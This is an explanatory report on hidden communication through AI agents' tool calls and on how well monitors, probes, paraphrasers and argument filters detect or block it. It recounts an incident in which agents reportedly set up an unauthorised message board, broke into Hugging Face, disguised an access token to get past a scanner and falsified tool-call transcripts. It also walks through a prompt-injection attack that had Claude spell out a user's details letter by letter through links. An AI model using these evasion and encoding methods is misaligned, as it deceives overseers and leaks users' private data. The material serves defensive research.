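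If every whole number from 1% to 64% had been equally likely, learning the growth figure would have given the observer 6 bits of information. That is one bit more than a query could hide in a choice among 32 equally likely phrasings, and the observer needed no code to learn the figure.

The researchers distinguish three levels of leakage. Intent leakage means that the observer can work out what the agent is researching. Answer leakage means that the observer can answer a question about the private documents when given the question. Full-information leakage, the most serious level, means that the observer can state a true private fact without being given a question, for example that Lee's Market's traffic grew by 15%. The main measure counts a task as leaking if the observer gets at least one private answer or fact fully or partly right, so it excludes tasks that reveal only the agent's intent.

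The researchers then trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in two ways.

| Version of the model | Whole chain correct | Tasks that leaked | Web queries per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Trained for task success only | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Trained for success and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

Training for success alone taught the model to search more, which gave the observer more queries to analyse. The privacy training added a penalty based on a classifier's estimate of the probability that a set of queries leaked something. A new batch of queries was penalised if this estimate exceeded 0.5, either for the batch alone or for the batch combined with recent queries. Suppose the classifier gives the earlier queries a probability of 0.3, the new batch 0.2, and all of them together 0.9. The new batch would not be penalised by itself, but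 the combination brings a penalty of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

The model trained this way learned to leave out revealing details. It named the company in 16.8% of its web queries, down from 42.9%, and included a percentage in 5.3%, down from 17.3%. Telling the original model to avoid leaks was much less effective. Its leakage fell only to 25.5%, mainly because it searched less.

The measured leak rates depend heavily on the observer and judge. On a sample of 100 tasks, the usual observer and judge found leaks in 7.3% of the privacy-trained model's tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 found them in 14.3%. The researchers also built the tasks so that private answers would feed into public searches, and gave the observer the complete list of queries from one task. A search provider would probably learn less if it saw only some of an agent's queries, or saw them mixed with other people's.

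### What the visited sites give away

An observer who cannot read an agent's queries can still learn a lot from the sites the agent visits. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) studies an observer, such as an internet provider or a company firewall, that sees only the IP addresses of the servers the agent contacts and when it contacts them. This observer sees visits to every site, while the website in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* saw only the agent's requests to that site.

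Research agents are unusually exposed to this because they visit 70 to 140 domains for a single request. From this trail, the attack recovered over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in users' prompts. That score uses the researchers' own measure of how closely a reconstructed prompt matches the original. It means the observer usually learned the subject and much of what the user wanted, but not that 73% of prompts were recovered word for word. Over several sessions, the attack also inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits with high accuracy.

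Checking the wording of queries would not stop this leak, because the choice and timing of visits reveal the information. Jeong and colleagues tried limiting the range of sites and obscuring the trail of visits. These measures hardly affected the agents' usefulness, but they reduced the attack's effectiveness by only 29% on average.

### Cover for a deliberate message

Frequent accidental leaks make deliberate ones easier to excuse and harder to find. Suppose a monitor flags every task whose queries reveal private information. At the rates in the table, the original Qwen model would set off about 340 alarms in 1,000 tasks without trying to leak anything. If it also leaked on purpose in ten other tasks, an investigator would have to find those ten among about 350 alarms, compared with only 75 for the privacy-trained model.

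A deliberate leak could take the same form as the growth figure, with each query harmless by itself. A monitor that checked every query separately would still miss it, so the leak would be steganography if the model meant to send it. The queries alone would not show whether the model intended this.

Ordinary research also leaves room for coded messages. The privacy-trained model answered questions about web documents almost as accurately as the model trained for success alone (66.3% against 66.8%), although it worded its queries differently and sent fewer of them, so the task evidently did not dictate the wording. This doesn't show how much either model could hide, because each model's queries might be quite predictable to someone who knew how it usually worded them.

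An agent could also hide more information by making more calls. At the illustrative 5 bits per query, 3.8 queries could hide 19 bits and 7.4 could hide 37. An agent that visits 100 sites, choosing each time between two equally useful ones, could hide up to 100 bits in its choices. Even an observer who saw only the server addresses could read those bits if they knew the code and the agent's alternatives.

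### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI passed each other a huge number of messages through their tool calls, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes these messages. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning.

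The agents were taking a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called the flag. Some of the tasks were impossible, and the agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. The agents shared access to Artifactory, a store from which they could install software, and one noticed that it could create directories there that others could see. It reasoned that it "could communicate via cache names", then created a directory named "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA" to ask for help with its task.

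Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

An agent created a directory by running a command, so the directory's name was part of a tool call's argument. This was a covert channel even in Lampson's original sense, because nobody had intended directory names to carry messages. But it was not steganography, because the messages were mostly abbreviated English and technical terms, with no attempt to hide them. METR believes that the agents began them with "zz" to get them noticed, since their usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order and would put these at the top.

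The files were harder to read because the agents had converted each one to text with a standard encoding and split it into pieces, about 180 on average. They did this to fit the files into directory names, not to hide them, and anyone can reverse the encoding without a key. METR identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489, and many of the others were damaged or incomplete. Agents also began to sign messages cryptographically after cases of mistaken identity, but a signature only helps to show who wrote a message and leaves the text readable.

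The agents could send far more by writing openly than by hiding information. The file encoding uses about 64 different characters, so each character carries 6 bits and a 200-character name carries 1,200. Hiding that much in search queries would take 240 queries at 5 bits each.

### Why plain text was enough

The agents did not need to hide their messages because hardly anyone was looking for them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the monitors the company used to read models' reasoning elsewhere did not run on these tests. OpenAI later tried its current monitoring system on the records and concluded that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

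One OpenAI team observed an agent using a message board in late May, but the staff who handled an outage in July did not know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a security alert on 27 June led staff to an improvised message board, and that they decided the test could continue. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach only a week after it happened. A channel can evidently go unchecked for weeks even when its messages are in plain text and some staff know about it.

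OpenAI also found messages in web addresses. Its made-up but typical example is an address that ends with one agent's answer to question 12 and a request for the answer to question 19. The punctuation appears as standard web address codes, such as "%3A" for a colon, which any browser can decode. A monitor that read the address would have little trouble understanding the message.

Nobody told these agents to contact each other, so the incident is evidence of propensity as well as capability. OpenAI believes the behaviour carried over from training in which it had allowed agents to work together. Serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. That model was for internal research only, and the tests lacked many of the safeguards on OpenAI's public products. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's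 usual instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It did not report the same comparison for unauthorised messages.

In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that agents the company had assigned to test its strengthened isolation had found ways to communicate between separate tasks. This is evidence that agents can do this, but not that they tend to.

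A similar exchange had already taken place in public. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes 18,000 messages that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's posted on a German wiki over six weeks, under 3,700 names. The agents shared test answers and ways around their restrictions. The software developer Simon Willison infers from the messages that the agents had to finish their tasks within a time limit and were leaving answers for each other. By his timeline, the activity stopped on 22 June apart from a last burst in early July. The messages were publicly readable for about two months before researchers found them in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website*.

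### What the agents did try to conceal

The agents wrote to each other openly, but they tried to deceive automated checks. A scanner rejected one agent's files because they contained an access token, a string that works like a password. The agent decided to disguise part of the token so that the scanner would not recognise it. Other agents described malicious files in bland terms, such as "parser format validation".

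The disguised token is the closest example in METR's report to a model hiding information in a tool call without being asked. The disguise was weak, like the substitutes that got past the word filter in Skaf's experiments, and a person who read the file might well have noticed the token. The bland descriptions hid the files' purpose from anyone who read only the descriptions, but they carried no secret message.

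The agents put much more effort into falsifying the record of their tool calls. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. Some broke out of their containers (the closed environments where their commands ran) and replaced part of the system that carried out tool calls. The transcript could then show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST".

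METR found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, with the preparations visible in the transcripts. Still, the technique could defeat a monitor that relies on the transcript, because the monitor never sees what the tool received. An agent that can falsify the record therefore doesn't have to disguise its message as an ordinary query.

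The agents wrote their messages about cheating plainly, in the same transcripts that they expected the scorer to read. They seem to have expected the scorer to look for the flag and how they got it, not to read everything. METR found that the agents often reasoned about avoiding automated checks but rarely about avoiding detection by people.

### Slang and shorthand

Messages can also be hard to understand when nobody is trying to hide anything. Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) reports on an experiment by Emergence, an AI lab in New York, which put agents into simulated societies. Within days, the agents began to develop their own expressions. Agents based on DeepSeek's models used "forge-smith" to mean an agent that made tools for others. Mistral's agents used "the ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times to warn each other that their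 past behaviour would count against them.

The headline exaggerates, since the article explains what most of these expressions mean. "A paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time" is odd, but it apparently describes a document that improved after three independent reviews. A phrase that agents repeat thousands of times also conveys little new information each time. None of the examples shows agents trying to hide anything from a reader.

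Evidence of a private code would require a comparison like the one Dineen and colleagues made, in which a receiver with experience of the sender understood messages that a newcomer could not. The article mentions no such test, but it does suggest that agents can settle on shared meanings without instructions, which is one requirement for a hidden code.

OpenAI's message board is better evidence that jargon can impede a monitor. METR's investigators had the messages, the agents' reasoning and AI assistance, yet at first they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project, when it was an agent's name. They never found out what the agents meant by "binding the forge". Other agents often seemed to understand messages that contained too little context for the investigators. METR suggests this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

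Such copies can leave out a lot and rely on the receiver to fill it in, as the two copies of Gemini did when their instructions did not fully specify a code. The directory names had limited space, so the agents had a good reason to abbreviate other than secrecy. But a monitor used to strange abbreviations would have more difficulty recognising one with a hidden meaning.

### Messages that nobody would have found

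We know only about the messages that somebody recognised as messages. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that, after the news about the German wiki, volunteers kept finding more sites that agents had used. The number of known cases therefore depends partly on how hard people look, and readable messages are the easiest to find.

The same problem affects METR's much more thorough search. The records from the part of Artifactory that served as the main message board contained about 20 million entries, and METR analysed the roughly 1.2 million that began with "zz". With help from an OpenAI researcher, it examined the other 18.8 million and found that they "did not look like intentional communication". Most of these seemed to come from agents trying to cheat on their tasks, often by requesting web addresses. But a well-hidden message would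 not look like communication either, and such requests could conceal one.

METR estimates that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board. To check this, it took 100 known messages and looked for the transcripts in which agents had written them. The result is good evidence that the transcripts left out few of the agents who wrote recognisable messages, but the check could not cover messages that METR had not recognised. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and agents running that model had taken part in the incident. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied in its analysis but could not rule it out.

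A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence the less likely it was to spot a hidden message. If a search has a 10% chance of spotting each message, it will miss all of them about 5% of the time when there are 28. If the chance is 1%, it will miss all of them equally often when there are about 300. Against a perfectly secure scheme, the search does no better than guessing, so finding nothing is no evidence that nothing is hidden. Nobody has measured these chances for the OpenAI records. To measure them, someone would have to plant hidden messages in similar records and count how many the search found.

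The agents' reasoning provides some independent evidence. They discussed cheating, stolen passwords and false transcripts quite freely in it, so an elaborate plan to hide messages would probably have left some trace. A code that grew out of habit, as may have happened in Dineen's experiment, might not have left one. But the agents on the message board had little reason to develop such a code, because nobody was blocking their plain messages. Their messages there are therefore a poor guide to what they would write if a monitor blocked every message it could understand.

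## How well hidden encoding can be detected or removed

An operator who suspects hidden messages can examine the text of the calls, the internal state of the model that wrote them, or the behaviour of whoever reads them. The operator can also alter or restrict arguments before they leave the system, which may destroy a hidden message even if nobody has detected it.

### What a monitor of the text misses

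A monitor can catch clumsy encoding by reading the text. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* found that models could not hide even short messages from a monitor under ordinary conditions. They succeeded when they could agree on a code and had a scratchpad that the monitor couldn't see.

A monitor that judges each call alone can miss a message spread over several. Suppose an honest model begins each query with "best" or "top" at random. A model hiding a yes-or-no answer could choose the first query's word at random, then use the same word in the second query for yes and the other word for no. Neither query contains the answer by itself, so a monitor that reads them separately can't find it even if it knows the code.

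A monitor can also miss a hidden message because it lacks the earlier interactions that gave a phrase its meaning. In one of the simulated security incidents run by Dineen and colleagues, Sol wrote "the investigation team remains assigned" whenever one connection was malicious and "the assigned team continues investigating" whenever another was. The receiver identified the connection in all 16 final cases with memory of the earlier rounds, and in six without it. Both phrases are true and unremarkable, so a monitor that sees only one summary has no reason to block either.

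*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a monitor gains from knowing the code and seeing more messages. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, read incident records and wrote short messages that assigned each incident to one of 16 routes. Each record also held a private bit that the routing didn't need. A program sampled up to 16 ordinary drafts and sent the first whose value under a public code matched the bit. A decoder recovered the bit in all 8,192 test rounds, and routing accuracy was 98.6%, compared with 98.9% for an honest sender.

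Monitors designed to detect generally odd text did no better than chance. A monitor given the selection rule reached an AUC of 0.645 on a single message (0.5 is guessing) and 0.972 over 16 messages. But Pandey and colleagues then used the same drafts to build a sender whose messages had the same distribution as an honest sender's. It conveyed the bit in 97.7% of rounds, and the AUC of the monitor given the rule fell to 0.540.

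That sender goes undetected because the monitor does not have access to the private bit behind each message. Suppose an honest model chooses between "office chairs" and "chairs for offices" at random, with equal probability, while a dishonest one chooses according to whether a purchase is going ahead. If half of all purchases go ahead, both models use each phrase equally often. Someone can tell them apart only by comparing each query with the corresponding purchase decision.

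The monitor in this study sits at the edge of a user's device and cannot see the private records. The operator of a tool-using model often can, because the secret is somewhere in the conversation that the model read. But the operator doesn't know which fact to compare with which feature of the wording. With 1,000 candidate facts and 100 features, the operator must check 100,000 pairs. If each fact and feature varies like a coin flip from call to call, a given pair has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching in all of 20 calls, so the whole search has roughly a 10% chance of turning up a false match. Twenty calls could therefore be enough to expose a simple fixed code, but not a sender that shares fresh secret key bits with its receiver, since Pandey and colleagues show that such a sender can remove even the link between fact and wording.

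### Reading the model's internal state

While a model writes, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that developers train on those numbers to recognise what the model is doing. In *MIRAGE*, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) trained one to recognise encoding.

The probe was tested on nine kinds of encoding, including ciphers, chains of synonyms, word lengths and first letters. For each test, it was trained only on the other eight kinds. Its average AUC was between 0.975 and 1.000 on eight open models, so it seems to respond to something that different encodings have in common.

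They then built a monitor for an agent with five tools and passwords or similar credentials in its instructions. Of the 126 scenarios, 45 were harmless and 81 were attacks, in which text planted in the agent's material told it to encode a credential and send it out. The model refused 27 of the attacks. While the model was writing, the monitor checked for signs that it was doing the encoding itself. This reading caught 31 attacks but missed 23 in which the model left the encoding to a tool, for example by writing code for an interpreter to run. A second reading, taken just before the model began to write, caught 19 of those 23. Combining the two readings gave an AUC of 0.918.

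Revankar and colleagues contrast this with 0.518 for "output-only detection". That detector used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and fluent text isn't surprising. Other detectors that saw only text did much better in the controlled tests, where perplexity also scored 0.518. A simple word-count classifier reached 0.818, and the Qwen model that wrote the text reached 0.903 when it reread the finished version. The probe reached 0.997, so its advantage over a good text detector is much smaller than in the headline comparison. But the probe was more dependable on unfamiliar codes. Its worst result on any one kind of encoding was 0.983, while the word-count classifier fell to 0.552.

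The probe's false alarm rate depended heavily on the model. On 46 scenarios with harmless encoding, such as a request to explain how a standard encoding works, the rate was 0% with Qwen-7B, 18.8% with Mistral-7B and 100% with Phi-3.5. The probe had an AUC of 1.000 on Phi-3.5 in the controlled tests, so a high AUC on clean examples evidently doesn't guarantee a usable monitor. Extra training examples lowered Mistral-7B's rate to about 5%.

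The probe raised no false alarms on 1,489 ordinary text responses. Its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.25%. At that rate, an operator whose agents make 100,000 calls a day would get 250 false alarms a day.

None of 120 attempts to evade the probe with prompts produced a recoverable secret without setting it off at its normal threshold. But nobody trained a model to evade it, and training could produce codes that prompting would not. All eight models tested were small (1.5 to 14 billion parameters), and planted instructions had told them to encode something. A sender like Sol, which may just repeat a phrase that worked before, might not show the same internal signs.

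A probe also needs access to the model's internal numbers. A company that runs an open model on its own machines has that access, but one that uses a model through an API usually has to rely on the developer for monitoring.

### Comparing two readers

Another approach ignores how the text looks and asks who benefits from it. Anwar and colleagues compare a Receiver, which may know the code, with a Sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Both answer the same question with and without the suspicious text. The text's usable information for each reader is the improvement it brings:

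I = score with the text − score without the text

The steganographic gap is the difference between the two improvements:

Δ = I(Receiver) − I(Sentinel)

Suppose the Receiver and the Sentinel must each judge whether a company plans to buy a rival, and each would be right 50% of the time by guessing. Seeing a set of search queries raises the Receiver's accuracy to 80% and the Sentinel's to 60%. These are improvements of 30 and 10 percentage points, so the gap is 20 points. Dividing the gap by the Receiver's improvement gives a normalised gap of 20/30, or 0.67, which means two-thirds of the information the Receiver got from the queries was unavailable to the Sentinel.

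In the security experiment by Dineen and colleagues, Sol's messages had a normalised gap of 0.98. They raised the receiver's accuracy to 73.8 points above guessing when the receiver had its history, but to only 1.2 points above guessing when it didn't.

The measure can in principle detect even a perfectly secure scheme, because the message is useful only if the Receiver acts on it. It also separates hidden codes from slanted wording. When Anwar and colleagues tested it on slanted loan summaries, like those Karpov calls dog-whistling, the Sentinel got at least as much from the tone as the Receiver did, so there was no positive gap.

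The result depends on the choice of Sentinel. In a coin-flip task where a trained model used code words for heads and tails, the normalised gap was 0.92 for a Sentinel that knew none of the words and 0.29 for one that knew half of them. Giving a Sentinel more time to reason narrowed the gap because it began to work out the code. In another test, a version of GPT-4.1 trained to reason in cipher had a smaller advantage over Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than over those based on GPT-5, so a model related to the sender may make a better Sentinel than a more advanced one. A weak Sentinel can produce a negative gap if it gains more from a readable text because it started from a lower score.

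Whether a test detects hidden encoding also depends on what its readers are asked to find. Anwar and colleagues enciphered the letters in some mathematical reasoning but left the numerals unchanged. Readers who could decode the cipher did about as well as readers who could not when the task was to find the answer, but much better when the task was to notice remarks about being tested. Similarly, an operator who asked whether an agent's queries revealed a planned purchase would learn nothing about a password hidden in the same queries.

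For tool calls, the main obstacle is finding the Receiver. If the queries go to another agent in the same system, the operator can copy that agent with its memory and test it. But the operator can't test an unknown person with access to a search company's logs. The method also requires that the operator can safely try out the Receiver's responses and that the message has its effect during the test, so it would miss a message meant for use next month.

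Anwar and colleagues propose the gap as an alternative to checks like the one Anthropic ran on Mythos Preview, which trained one model on original reasoning and another on paraphrases. They point out that encoded reasoning would look harmless if the paraphrase preserved the code or if the model in training failed to learn it. A paraphraser that dropped a useful step could also cause a false alarm. The gap avoids these problems because it compares two readers of the same text.

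### Looking for transfer between training tasks

A developer might also want to know whether a model is capable of hidden reasoning before the model uses it. *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (Shiromani and three co-authors, December 2026) proposes detecting this capability through transfer, the improvement on one task that comes from training on another. In principle, training on one task that uses hidden reasoning should improve performance on another such task more if the model already has the skill than if it has to learn it from scratch.

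The choice of tasks will matter a great deal, because models can learn to pass hidden messages without learning to reason in them, as Schulz and colleagues found. Transfer between tasks that only require passing messages would therefore be weak evidence about hidden reasoning. The visible task matters too. When nine models were given worked examples but no training, only GPT-5.5 could reason secretly inside answers to the knapsack problem. It solved the hidden problem 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately. None of the models measurably benefited from hiding the work in ordinary prose, so a test built only on prose would have missed GPT-5.5's ability.

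### Rewriting the message

Rewriting every message before delivery may remove hidden content without anyone having to detect it. This worked well against the trained model in *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography*. Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased the model's texts under 13 prompts, ranging from minimal edits to complete restructuring. The share of bits decoded incorrectly rose from 12.8% to 48.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. If the errors are independent, a text meant to carry 128 bits would carry about 0.06 bits after rewriting.

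That model's code depended on its exact choice of tokens, and the model had no opportunity to adjust to the paraphraser, whereas Dineen's agents did. When a separate copy of Sol rewrote the final messages of agent pairs that already had a code, the receiver's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%. Assuming the errors were spread evenly over the wrong answers, the information carried by each message fell from about 1.9 bits to about 0.14.

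Dineen and colleagues then ran three new games in which the paraphraser rewrote every message from the first round. The pairs learned more slowly than in matching games without rewriting, and finished at 75%, 87.5% and 87.5% accuracy instead of 100%. On the same assumption, their average final accuracy corresponds to about 1.1 bits per message, more than half of the two bits available. The results were similar in all three games, but three is a small sample.

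A likely explanation is that feedback favoured whatever differences survived the rewriting. A paraphraser that keeps the meaning of a message has to keep some trace of which facts the sender chose to mention and what it emphasised. An operator who tests a paraphraser only against existing codes would miss codes that adapt in this way and overestimate the protection the paraphraser gives.

Rewriting also damaged legitimate content. In one case, a rewrite changed available logs to logs under active review, which could mislead someone handling a real incident. Dineen and colleagues judged that only 28 of the 160 rewrites of established messages preserved the facts of an original that had itself kept to the report. The receiver answered correctly on all 28 of those messages before rewriting and on 12 (43%) afterward. That is close to the overall figure, so garbled facts alone do not explain the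 loss of accuracy.

A paraphraser can also expose a code instead of destroying it. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite coin-flip reasoning, rewarding it for a small steganographic gap and penalizing it if the Receiver's answer changed. The model nearly closed the gap, mostly by making the hidden information readable to the Sentinel. An operator would usually prefer exposing the code to destroying it, because exposure leaves evidence. But the training required a Receiver that could already decode the hidden information, which an operator facing an unknown code doesn't have.

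### What software can change in an argument

No published study seems to have measured how much hidden information survives when software rewrites a model's search queries or code. The paraphrasing results come from prose, which can be reworded without changing its meaning, but rewording some arguments would change what the tool call does. The table gives examples of what software could do with each kind of argument.

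| Argument | Possible change before the call runs | What could still carry a message |
|---|---|---|
| Search query | Reword it | The subject and the level of detail |
| Code | Standardise the layout, strip comments, rename variables | The choice of method |
| Name for a new file | Replace it with a name chosen by the software | Nothing in the name |
| Existing identifier, such as an order number | None | Which valid record the model picks |
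| Several independent lookups | Run them in alphabetical order | Which lookups the model makes |

Rewording a query is risky when the exact words matter. A search for a quoted sentence, an error message or a drug's code name may fail after a small change. Code is easier to alter safely because a formatter can change its layout without changing what the code does, although renaming parts of the code can break other programs that depend on it.

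An identifier has to stay exact, but when only one value is correct, as with the shop's basket code, it has no room for a hidden message. Strings that the model makes up, such as random file names, are more dangerous. The operator can remove that risk by having other software choose them.

### Fixed forms

The strongest restriction is to accept only arguments from a fixed list. Pandey and colleagues tried this in their routing task, using software that worked out which of the 16 routes a message meant and passed on only that route's standard name. The receiver made exactly the same decisions as before, because it had only ever used the route.

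The wording could then carry no information, so the sender could signal the private bit only by choosing a wrong route. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for every route, the leak per message, in bits, is guaranteed to be at most twice the rate of routing errors. At an error rate of 1.4%, the limit is 0.028 bits per message, so leaking one bit takes at least 36 messages. The limit holds even if the sender and receiver share a secret key, which is enough to defeat a monitor that only reads the messages.

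The guarantee was practical here because a list of 16 options covered the whole task. A booking tool could work similarly, with fixed fields for dates, airports and cabin class. This approach wouldn't work for a search engine, because users' queries can't all be listed in advance.

### Sending only what the task needs

A less drastic measure is to remove the parts of a call that the tool doesn't need. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) cites a survey in which 36.9% of 2,344 API descriptions for OpenAI's custom assistants had at least one loosely defined text field, such as "notes" or "context". Models tend to fill such fields with whatever information they have about the user.

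Before a tool call is sent, ArguShield checks where each value came from, whether the task needs it and whether this particular tool should receive it. It then sends the value, asks the user for permission or removes it. In a hotel booking, it might send the dates, ask the user before including a phone number and remove a passport number that the hotel hadn't asked for.

Fu and Fu tested this with four models on 120 made-up tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. Each cell in the table shows the average across the four models, first for everyday tasks and then for high-risk tasks.

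| Protection | Private values sent without permission | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% / 76% | 97% / 97% |
| A privacy instruction in the prompt | 4% / 4% | 75% / 69% |
| ArguShield | 9% / 6% | 97% / 97% |

The instruction prevented slightly more disclosure but made the models fail far more tasks. But ArguShield's completion rate assumes that the user approves every request the task depends on. Real users might refuse some requests, or get tired of being asked and approve everything.

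These tests covered private values that models sent openly. A filter like this could still reduce hidden messages by leaving some fields empty. It also removes values that it can't trace to a reliable source, so it would probably stop a random-looking string in a notes field. It would do little about a secret in the wording of a query that has to be sent, because none of ArguShield's three questions covers the choice between synonyms.

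### Limiting which addresses a model can open

In Anthropic's Claude chat application, the model may open only web addresses that the user has typed or that its search tool has returned. This blocks the usual prompt injection, in which the model adds private details to an address and visits it.

Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, describes how Ayush Paul got around this. Claude could also open links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, each leading to a page with more links, and told Claude that it had to spell out the user's name to get past a security check. Claude did so, giving the site the user's name, home city and employer. The site itself had supplied every address Claude opened. Each visit conveyed one letter, a choice among 26 links that carries up to 4.7 bits.

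Paul's instructions were in plain text and the spelling was easy to read, so this was not steganography. A model with a hidden code could have used the same links less conspicuously.

Anthropic closed the gap by no longer letting Claude follow links from pages it has fetched. A site can no longer control which addresses Claude chooses from, but people do much of their research by following links. If a user asks Claude to read the reports listed on an archive's index page, Claude can now open a report only if a search returns its address or the user pastes it in.

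## How much a tool channel could leak if a model had a motive

An operator who knows how many bits a model can hide in one call still has to work out how much the model could leak over days or weeks, and whether that is enough to do damage. A model also needs a motive to use the channel, and the motive affects what it would send and to whom.

### Calls times bits

The simplest estimate multiplies two numbers:

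leaked bits = number of calls × reliable bits per call

Tool calls can leak information only if someone who knows the code can read them and the monitor misses the message, no matter how much the calls could hold. "Reliable" bits are those left for the message after the sender has added enough redundancy for the receiver to correct any errors.

A monitor that misses most calls can still stop a long message. Suppose it catches each call with probability *q*, independently of the others, and the operator shuts the agent down after the first catch. Then a message of *n* calls gets through in full with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is 1%, a 10-call message gets through 90% of the time, a 100-call message 37% of the time, and a 1,000-call message about once in 23,000 attempts.

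Because we lack measurements on tool calls, the estimates below assume that tool calls can carry hidden information at the same rates as messages between agents and generated prose.

### A key in 68 messages

In the security experiment by Dineen and colleagues, the receiver identified one of four equally likely findings with 98.8% accuracy. If its mistakes fell evenly on the three wrong findings, each message carried

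log₂ 4 − [0.988 × log₂(1/0.988) + 0.012 × log₂(1/0.012)] − 0.012 × log₂ 3 ≈ 1.89 bits

A perfect message would carry two bits. The calculation subtracts the uncertainty about whether the receiver is right (the part in brackets) and, when it is wrong, the uncertainty about which other finding is correct. At 1.89 bits each, 68 messages could carry a 128-bit encryption key. The agents would first need a learning period, which lasted 60 rounds in the experiment.

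This assumes that the pair could use its code for something new. Sol's partner used Sol's wording to identify the malicious connection. To send a key, the agents would have to agree that the four connections now stood for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and that the pieces of the key came in order. Dineen and colleagues didn't test whether they could.

The figure of 68 also assumes independent errors and ideal error correction. Without error correction, if the sender split the key into 64 two-bit pieces, all of them would arrive correctly 46% of the time. But a receiver that had a file encrypted with the key could use it to test guesses. If it also tried the 192 keys that differ from its first guess in one piece, its chance of success would rise to 82%.

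The time this takes depends on how often the agents have a legitimate reason to write. A security provider that writes three updates a day would need 23 days to send 68 messages. If the customer replaced the key every day, the channel would carry fewer than six bits of each key before it expired.

The monitor matters even more. A stricter monitor would have blocked 92 of the 320 final summaries by Sol and Terra. If it blocked messages at random at that rate, and the first block ended the leak, an average of 2.5 messages would get through, carrying fewer than five bits in total. A sender that learned what the monitor blocks would leak much more.

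### A trained model's search queries

The model in *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* has a raw rate of 1.8 bits per token, so it would put about 22 bits into a 12-token query. At most about 9.7 of those bits would be reliable after error correction. A 128-bit key would then take 14 queries, which the research agents in *MosaicLeaks* would send over two to four tasks.

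This estimate makes four assumptions:

- Somebody has trained the model to hide messages.
- The receiver has the matching decoder and whatever context it needs.
- The query reaches the receiver unchanged.
- An honest model would find enough plausible tokens at each step for 1.8 bits to fit.

The last assumption is the most doubtful for search queries. At the low figure of 0.26 bits per token, leaking the key would take at least 41 queries.

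Paraphrasing nearly closes this channel. With paraphrasing, the error rate is 48.7%, so a 12-token query can reliably carry only about 0.01 bits, and leaking the key would take roughly 12,000 queries. That rate is an average over all the paraphrasing prompts, so the least effective ones may have let more information through.

### From one fact to a terabyte

The table compares four payloads. The page of text is 3,000 characters at 8 bits each, although compression could shrink it considerably. The terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, represents the weights of a very large model.

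| Payload | Bits | Agents with a learned code (1.89 bits per message) | Trained model (9.7 bits per query) | Same model, paraphrased (0.01 bits per query) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One yes/no fact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 185 |
| A 128-bit key | 128 | 68 | 14 | 12,000 |
| A page of text | 24,000 | 12,700 | 2,500 | 2.3 million |
| A terabyte of weights | 8 × 10¹² | 4.2 trillion | 830 billion | 760 trillion |

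Hiding data in the wording of queries is far too slow for stealing weights. Even with the trained model and no paraphrasing, sending the weights out at a million queries a day would take more than 2,000 years. An agent that could upload files over a one-gigabit connection would need a little over two hours, so limits on outgoing data protect weights far more than any check on the wording of queries.

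Only a large operation could leak a page of text. A company whose agents make 100,000 searches a day would send the 2,500 queries needed in well under an hour. But the agents would have to divide the page between them without sending the same part twice, and the receiver would have to put the parts in order. Keeping track of the parts would use some of the bits.

A yes/no fact fits in a single message, and even paraphrasing the messages may not stop it from leaking. If the sender used every bit it could hide to repeat the same answer, each bit would be slightly more likely than not to arrive correctly after paraphrasing. After 185 queries, a receiver that took the majority would be right 95% of the time. Some research agents visit websites so often that two or three requests from a user might produce that many queries.

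### Why few bits may not mean little harm

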